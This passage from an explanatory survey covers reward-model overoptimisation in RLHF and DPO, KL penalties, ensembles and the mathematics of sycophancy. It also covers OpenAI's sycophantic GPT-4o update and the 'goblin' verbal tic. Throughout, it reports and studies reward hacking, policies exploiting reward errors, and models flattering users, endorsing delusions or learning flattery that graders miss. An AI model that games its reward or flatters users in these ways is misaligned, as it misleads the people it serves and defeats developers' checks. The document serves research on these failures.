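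The researchers argue that a policy under pressure to be brief drops expressions of doubt first, because they take up space and reward models tend to score them poorly. This explains the rise in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, which may also have happened because shorter answers left the policy less room to work out the facts.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without strengthening another. Twelve found that a policy's answers improved but did not report changes in other unwanted features, and 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true quality. The researchers prove that testing a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether the repair will remove a bias without strengthening another, even if the test includes the true quality of every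 answer, because the outcome depends on which answers a policy moves towards during training. They recommend using the repaired model for best-of-N or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

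## How does training against a reward model enlarge its errors?

Early users of RLHF often ran into overoptimisation, but measuring it carefully takes many new human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a second reward model instead of people to provide the labels.

### A gold standard and a proxy

The researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels and optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning (PPO). Because they could score any answer with both models, they could track how the two scores diverged.

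The proxy score kept rising under both methods. The gold score rose at first, flattened out and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The starting model's average score counts as zero. The constants a and b come from fitting the curve, and differ between the two methods and between reward models. For best-of-N, a is the initial rate of improvement, and b determines how quickly overoptimisation reduces that rate. Multiplying out the first formula gives a × d − b × d², whose slope is a − 2b × d. The slope reaches zero at d = a/(2b), so the gold score peaks there. At twice that distance, the answers score no better on average than the starting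 model's. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25, which put the peak at d = 2.

| N | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 samples. A developer who drew 60,000 samples would use 400 times as much computing as one who stopped at the peak, and would lose a third of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after testing up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to N = 60,000.

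Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and also a larger one to overoptimise. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference. It calculated the highest reward that any method could reach at a given KL divergence. On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to that maximum, while PPO, DPO and another reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, fell well short. A developer therefore can't take a safe KL limit from best-of-N experiments and apply it to reinforcement learning.

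### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of equal width. Choosing high-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for favorable noise, so average true quality keeps rising by half a point for each extra point of proxy score, however high the score goes.

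Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if the reward model has learned to prefer longer answers, a policy can exploit this by writing answers longer than any in that data, so long that the extra text makes them worse. The researchers had seen policies do this in other experiments.

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization, with b shrinking smoothly as they grew. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. Training on the same data four times instead of once did not improve the gold score, while four times as much new data improved it substantially. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked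 at almost the same KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score achievable with a proxy grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root only from 2.8 to 3.6. In their theory, the KL divergence that a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm itself, so each hundredfold increase in data allows about 4.6 more units. They tested this by choosing among or reweighting sampled answers and did not train policies.

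Collecting new labels as the policy changes should make better use of annotators. If a developer splits the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that a and b stay the same in every round, and they did not test it experimentally.

These results all measure the gap between a proxy reward model and the labels it was trained on. If annotators prefer flattering answers, a gold model trained on their choices also gives those answers higher scores, so more flattery would count as an improvement. Real overoptimisation can therefore start earlier than these curves show.

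### Direct preference methods overoptimise too

DPO still overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same implicit reward. GPT-4 judged whether the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

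Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from their starting point. With a light penalty on KL divergence, policies often did best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest model, when trained with IPO, declined little or not at all.

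The cause seems to differ from that in ordinary RLHF. Suppose the base model writes answers A and B equally often, and annotators split evenly between them. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that writes each half the time has the same loss as one that writes each 1% of the time and writes C, an answer no annotator has seen and which could be nonsense, the other 98% of the time. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model would have to score C highly before the policy moved towards it, whereas here C gains probability because A and B lose it. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

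Developers also can't detect the problem by checking how well the implicit reward predicts preferences. Among models of the same size, the reward's accuracy had no clear relationship to the quality of the summaries.

### What a KL penalty can prevent

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the base model. In theory, the best policy under this penalty weights answers by exp(β × reward), where a weaker penalty means a larger β. The effect of an error in the reward therefore grows exponentially with β. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer by 2 points and scores another correctly. The odds of the overrated answer over the other are about 7 times what they should be at β = 1, 55 times at β = 2, and 22,000 times at β = 5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that this exponential term drives the loss of true reward.

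In experiments, the penalty has mostly acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that a penalised policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, but its gold score was no better than that of an unpenalised policy at the same divergence. They warned that the result might depend on their training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar failure with a newer policy trained against an LLM judge. Penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 all left about as much reward hacking as no penalty, according to a stronger judge. But a weight of 0.1 corresponds to a β of 10, which is still heavy optimisation pressure if scores differ by a point or more. A strong enough penalty must eventually prevent reward hacking, because it keeps the policy at the base model, but it then prevents improvement as well.

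Even a strong KL penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose one in a billion of the base model's answers triggers a fault and scores 100,000. A policy that writes such an answer once in a thousand tries raises its average score by about 100 without improving its other answers, while its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.013. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that such policies always exist when the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. The penalty can protect against large errors that are very rare and unrelated to true quality, but it may not if they are related to quality.

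The penalty can also hold back useful learning. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case in which the grader accepted both honest solutions and hacks, and training happened to reduce the share of hacks among the accepted answers. Strengthening the penalty pulled the policy back to the base model's mixture of honest solutions and hacks, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. Some developers now omit the penalty when they train models to reason. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two such projects, at least one of which used rule-based rewards. These projects are weak evidence that developers could safely drop the penalty with a learned reward model, whose errors are probably larger. Still, the paper's main point seems right that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not correct the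 reward itself.

### What an ensemble can prevent

Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores, so that a bad answer scores highly only if most of the models overrate it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles reduced overoptimisation both in reinforcement learning and when choosing among sampled answers. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in their final training. Some forms of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar mistakes.

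The arithmetic of averages explains the limit. If J reward models have errors of equal variance, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

variance of one model's error × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance to 60% of a single model's. Adding more models can't bring it below 50%. For training, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the one that training on the members' shared average scores would produce. Those average scores include any bias the members share.

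Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that developers cannot use disagreement among an ensemble's reward models to detect an error that all the models share. If five reward models all overrate confident answers by one point, they give exactly the same scores as five accurate models would in a world where confident answers really were one point better. Only outside evidence, such as a check of the facts, can distinguish the two cases.

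They also tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and up to five reward models chose among them. Compared with single reward models, the full ensemble greatly reduced how much the winning answer's score overstated its quality, but it raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Choosing by the plain average of the reward models' scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Five more complex ways of using the scores did no better than this average. The model writing the answers was very weak, so these percentages may not carry over to stronger ones.

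### When does a behaviour become more common?

The curves for gold scores describe overall quality. A developer may care more about one behaviour, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. The correlation rule that Shapira and colleagues proved covers this case, and it also gives the size of the change. If training reaches the best policy for the reward, then for any prompt,

change in how often the behaviour occurs = covariance of the behaviour with exp(β × reward) / Z

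The covariance is over the base model's answers, and Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over them. When each answer either agrees or corrects, the rule means that training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(β × reward) is larger among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones.

Suppose 30% of the base model's answers agree with a user's false claim and the rest correct it, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above the corrections. Training then multiplies the ratio of agreeing answers to corrections by e^β, as with the two answers about bread. The share of agreeing answers rises to 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2.

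The shift also depends on how evenly the base model's answers were split. If only 1% of them agree with the claim, agreement rises to 2.7% at β = 1. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model confident in its knowledge is largely protected. That holds under moderate optimization pressure, but at β = 5 the same one-point advantage would raise agreement from 1% to 60%.

### Less sycophancy at first, more later

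The rule amounts to comparing ordinary average rewards when pressure is weak. Under strong pressure, the highest-scoring answers dominate the comparison, which can then give the opposite result.

Suppose all corrections score 0. Of the agreeing answers, 90% are clumsy and score −1, while 10% are charming and score 4. Agreeing answers then average −0.5, so the reward model seems to discourage agreement. At β = 0.1, the average of exp(β × reward) is 0.96 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, so agreement falls slightly. At β = 1, the charming answers raise the average for agreement to 5.8, while the average for corrections stays at 1, so agreement rises.

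| Optimisation | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Training, β = 0.1 | 29% |
| Training, β = 1 | 71% |
| Training, β = 2 | 99% |
| Best of 4 | 12% |
| Best of 16 | 39% |
| Best of 64 | 86% |

Charming agreement makes up 3% of the base model's answers but 67% of the policy's at β = 1. The reversal is even sharper with best-of-N. With four samples, there is usually no charming answer, and a correction outscores the clumsy ones. With 64 samples, there is nearly always a charming answer, and it scores highest. Shapira and colleagues prove a separate rule for best-of-N, in which an answer's rank among the base model's answers replaces its exponential reward. They also construct the opposite example, in which a few very high-scoring corrections cause agreement to rise under weak optimization pressure and fall under strong pressure.

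A developer who checked this reward model with best-of-4 would see sycophancy fall by more than half and might conclude that the model was safe to train on. This might also explain why best-of-N and reinforcement learning affected sycophancy differently with the reward model for Claude 2, but the study of that model did not examine the highest-scoring answers separately.

### How biased labels produce the reward gap

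Training can amplify a reward for agreement, which Shapira and colleagues trace to pairs in which one answer agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' choices exactly, the average reward for agreement minus the average reward for correction equals the average, across these pairs, of the logarithm of the odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer. For example, annotators who choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time produce the one-point advantage used above. If the model fits only roughly, the reward still favours agreement as long as the annotators' bias is large enough compared with the model's errors.

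Counting wins can misidentify which kind of answer gets the higher average reward. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine tenths of these pairs, and only 1% of the time in the rest, where it is absurd. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log odds of being chosen are −0.09 because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. It therefore gets the lower average reward.

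Annotators might prefer a supportive answer both when a user overestimates a risk and when a user underestimates it. The reward model would then learn a bias toward agreement, whatever the user's opinion, even from data that covers both sides of every issue.

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy reflects the preferences in the data rather than a failure of reward modelling. But their proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. A real reward model that fails to detect some false claims can learn to reward agreement even from sensible annotators' preferences, so better labelling alone might not prevent sycophancy.

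They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the annotator wrote the prompt. Someone who believes a false claim may put it in a prompt and then prefer the answer that confirms it, while another annotator may not share the mistake. Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts and prefer answers that agree with them, which fits this conjecture but doesn't establish it. A direct test would have the person who wrote each prompt and another annotator label the same pair of answers.

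### Do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with the user. They took questions from standard tests of factual knowledge and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user asked a question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and then suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

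On about 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the mistaken user had a higher average score than answers that corrected the mistake. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. A policy trained on these scores would therefore learn to agree with many mistaken users.

The exact percentage is uncertain. The instructions changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and the reward models may have given higher scores to an encouraging tone. Not every prompt contained a mistake. In one of three prompts that the researchers drew at random, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were also small, and commercial ones may be better at detecting errors.

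The second experiment tested whether the reward gap predicts the effect of optimisation. The researchers divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score, then used best-of-N to choose among answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The theory predicts this result, but it wasn't guaranteed, because the gap was measured on answers that other models had been instructed to write. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its starting point, though one pair of models can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

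### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

If a developer can't remove the bias from the labels, the reward can include a penalty for agreeing with false claims. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement:

penalty = (1/β) × log(average of exp(β × reward) for agreement / the same average for correction)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. The penalty produces the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have reached, among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the base model does. In the example with a one-point advantage, the penalty is one point, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example with charming answers, the penalty is zero at β = 0.1, 1.8 points at β = 1 and 2.8 points at β = 2. A developer who increased the optimisation pressure would therefore have to recalculate the penalty.

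The penalty only prevents an increase, so a base model that agrees with 30% of false claims still agrees with 30% of them after training. Calculating the penalty separately for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty that keeps average agreement constant across all prompts with false claims. They did not train a model with it, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N sampling less sycophantic.

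Detecting agreement is the harder problem. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong and the answer endorses the mistake, and training will push the policy toward endorsements that the detector misses. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the agreeing answers in the one-point example and consistently misses the other 10%, perhaps because they endorse the claim only by implication. At β = 1 the penalty works almost as intended, and agreement rises from 30% to 33%. At β = 5 the policy writes mostly answers that the detector misses, and it agrees with the false claim 87% of the time.

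## What has gone wrong in deployed systems?

Researchers running an experiment on overoptimisation can check a policy against a known gold standard. A company that runs a chatbot has no such standard, so it has to rely on complaints, usage figures and its own tests to notice that training has gone wrong. OpenAI has published accounts of two such failures. An update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, and from late 2025 several of the company's models mentioned goblins more and more often. Outsiders can't check the internal data behind either account.

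### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI updated it by testing many small changes separately and then combining them into one new model. The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, what information about them it kept between conversations, and how recent its training data was. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

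Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't said what that signal was or how much weight each reward had, but invented numbers can show how such a failure might happen. Suppose the combined reward scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.1. If the base model writes both kinds equally often and β is 10, the policy gives the honest answer 88% of the time before the changes, 73% with any one of them and 27% with all three. A team that tested each change separately would see only the drop to 73%, and only if it measured flattery.

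OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before it released the update. It ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions, known as offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new model and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not yet part of its launch process. The company released the update because of the users' positive reactions.

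The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that it also supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions as well. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

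The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account of 2 May attributed it to the combined changes and called this an "early assessment". It said that the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory had a broad effect. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs reward, which would directly test whether that reward contributed.

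Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the experts. OpenAI largely agreed and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

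These changes are sensible, but a rule that testers' impressions can block a launch may be hard to apply. "Slightly off" is vague, and expert testers presumably say similar things about updates that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI hasn't reported how often its testers' doubts have proved right.

### The goblin metaphors

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less serious fault that took much longer to trace. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

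The words became more common again with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to be a playful and wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

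The prompt asked for playfulness, which could explain some of this by itself. To find out whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

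The comparison was between answers to the same task, so the task's subject can't explain the result. But the reward may only have favoured a more playful style that goblins tended to accompany, as lists can accompany better answers. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not a measure of how much a goblin raised the score. Even a small increase could have had a large effect under strong optimisation pressure.

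### Growth without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, yet creature words also became more common in answers written without that prompt. OpenAI found that, during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of answer. Their frequencies could still differ greatly. If mentions rose from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.03% of the others, both rates would have tripled, but mentions would still be 100 times as common in Nerdy answers.

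OpenAI infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other answers, which is plausible because the same weights produce all of its answers. But another reward in the same training run might also have slightly favoured creature words, and OpenAI has not described a run without the Nerdy reward that would rule this out.

Outside researchers have tested whether goblins spread in this way. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on example answers that mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt for every example in a given run. They then counted mentions of goblins in the model's answers under that prompt and under others.

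The training prompt strongly affected how far the habit spread to other prompts. When the larger model trained under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60% of answers with that prompt and 51% with other prompts. After training under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the gap was 62 percentage points. In general, habits spread less when the training prompt produced internal activity further from the model's usual state. The correlation was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.59 for the larger one.

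This result seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, since the Nerdy prompt also describes a playful mentor. But Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training can make later habits spread. They trained a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under particular prompts. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and other prompts was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 for a model without the goblin training. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so a habit learned under one personality might spread more easily in them. The goblin experiments trained much smaller models on example answers, so they can't show what happened in OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

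Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that such habits can be contained by adding a penalty for changing how the model answers without a system prompt. For the smaller model trained under the "helpful assistant" prompt, the penalty reduced mentions of goblins under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one leaves the model free to change under the training prompt.

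### From one model's answers to the next model's training data

Habits can also pass from one model to another through training data. Developers often save answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for later models to imitate. OpenAI describes the resulting loop as follows:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic, such as goblins.
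3. The model writes more answers with the tic as training continues.
4. Developers include some of those answers in the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns by imitation.
5. The model trained on them produces the tic more readily.

The later model can acquire the tic without ever receiving the reward that started it. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 10% of its Nerdy answers and 0.1% of its ordinary ones, and a developer builds a training set with one Nerdy answer for every nine ordinary ones. About 1.1% of the examples then contain goblins. If the developer leaves out the system prompts, a new model has no sign that the goblins belong to one personality, so if it imitates the examples accurately, it would mention goblins in ordinary answers about eleven times as often as the old model did. The same answers could also end up in preference pairs. If goblins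 appeared in answers that won for unrelated reasons, the reward model could learn to use them as another shortcut for judging quality.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the model's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 still mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5.

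The contaminated data and the rise in mentions were both measured, but it is only a reasonable inference that the data caused the rise. GPT-5.5 may also have trained on the Nerdy reward before OpenAI removed it, and the published account doesn't separate the two influences. Training a second copy of the model on filtered examples would separate them, but it would be an expensive way to study a verbal tic.

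OpenAI added an instruction to GPT-5.5's system prompt in Codex. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction, which appeared twice, was never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction limits these mentions but doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who don't want it.

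### Why the tests missed both faults

The A/B test of the GPT-4o update measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. The reward used to train the model also included thumbs data. If users tend to approve of flattery, the reward makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then counts as an improvement in the test. Testing on more users would only have measured the same mistaken preference more precisely. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval, but they tested too little for sycophancy to catch it.

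The goblins went unnoticed for a different reason. OpenAI points out that most faults show up as a falling test score or a sudden change in a training measurement, whereas a single "little goblin" in an answer is harmless and may be charming. The fault was in how often the word appeared across thousands of answers, and a reward or test that scores answers one at a time can't detect that. Once somebody counted the word, the problem was easy to see. OpenAI could therefore have caught it earlier by routinely comparing word frequencies between models, without choosing in advance which words to check.

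Flattery may have a similar effect over time. One flattering answer does little harm, but a user who receives them for months may come to trust bad plans. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings miss this harm because each one records a reaction to a single answer. This is probably part of what OpenAI meant by short-term feedback.

Adding a test for the missing behaviour helps, but developers may then be tempted to train on its results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On conversations chosen to provoke sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast version 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% among paying ones.

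Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025) that a model trained in this way may learn to flatter people without their noticing. Mowshowitz accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term but considers it more dangerous later on. OpenAI's figures can't rule this out, because the company doesn't say whether the grader that supplied the reward also measured the results. If it did, any flattery it missed in training would also be missing from the test scores. Human reviewers who had no part in building the grader could check a sample of the answers it passed.

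OpenAI has since widened its launch tests. Its safety report *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) includes simulated conversations about emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm, although it has no section on sycophancy. In self-harm conversations designed to be difficult, 9.9% of messages from the new default model for paying users broke OpenAI's rules, a significant increase from 3.3% for its predecessor. A trial with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model while it continued to investigate why the two results differed. The trial counted bad responses rather than users' approval, so it avoided the main flaw of the GPT-4o test. But few ordinary conversations are about self-harm, so the trial could easily have missed an increase in bad responses in those conversations.

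## Do written rubrics and AI judges avoid these faults?

A developer who distrusts annotators' choices can write a rubric describing what makes an answer good and have an LLM judge apply it. People still decide what counts as good, but they put their criteria in words that others can read, rather than picking the better answer in thousands of comparisons.

### Principles in place of choices

The method goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic. The team wrote a short list of principles, most of which asked for the less harmful answer in slightly different terms. A model answered harmful requests, criticised and rewrote its answers using a principle, and then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. In the second stage, it wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model chose between them using a principle drawn at random from the list.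 The team trained a reward model on these choices and then continued as in ordinary RLHF. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness.

Written principles are easier to correct than human votes. If a developer using Chatbot Arena votes that went against refusals wants refusals of toxic requests to win, they have to find those pairs and reverse their labels. With a written principle, the developer adds a sentence and has the AI judge label every pair again. Anyone who disagrees with the sentence can also see what to dispute, whereas a label doesn't show whether the annotator cared about accuracy or brevity.

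Training on principles did not prevent overoptimisation. When trained for too long, some of Anthropic's models became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which was easier than collecting new labels.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is a much longer standard. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it publishes the document partly to make AI that more people can understand and help shape. The company revised it on 29 October 2026, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover the situation.

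The new version has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI also added guidance on inferring what people want from conversations and memories, and dropped most of its detailed rules on style.

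Readers can criticize a written specification in ways that nobody could criticize a reward model by looking at its weights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thought most of the line edits were improvements, but mainly complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases.

However, a published standard is useful only if training makes the model follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Reuters report. The February 2025 version already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, but OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update two months later.

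Someone also has to turn broad values into instructions that a judge can apply. "Care" and "honesty" conflict when a user is both upset and wrong, and whoever writes the rubric has to decide which comes first or leave that to the judge.

### How a kind value becomes a rubric for agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether rubrics for desirable values can teach a model to be sycophantic. They started with 3,602 values from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations between people and AI, and searched for the ones most likely to cause trouble.

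Claude 4 Sonnet first rated how likely each value was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. It rated 2,072 values, including helpfulness, at least 3 out of 5. For 200 of these, the researchers showed the model 20 pairs of answers, one sycophantic and one appropriate, and asked which answer a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer. It picked the sycophantic one 80% of the time on average, and 55% of the time for safety. These figures are probably too high, because the question described how the value might lead to sycophancy. The researchers then chose 20 dissimilar values, such as empathy, courtesy and mentorship.

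Claude Opus wrote the rubrics. Its instructions were to write criteria for judging answers by a given value, with no mention of sycophancy, but many of the rubrics defined that value largely as agreement with the user. Under the social harmony rubric, the best answers "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and under the courtesy rubric, a great answer never contradicts the user.

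Each value also had a second rubric that stressed its opposite. For courtesy this was blunt honesty, and for social harmony it was willingness to disagree and correct.

### Training against the rubrics

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B separately against each of the 40 rubrics and once against a neutral judge. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored each from 1 to 5. The training algorithm, GRPO, then made answers that scored above the average of the eight more probable and those that scored below it less probable.

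GRPO also divides the difference between each answer's score and the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can magnify a slight preference. If seven answers score 3 and a flattering one scores 4, the flattering answer is about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. It would be just as far above if it scored 5 and the others scored 1, so the push towards flattery is equally strong in both cases. A judge that favours agreement only when answers are otherwise equal can therefore still have a considerable effect.

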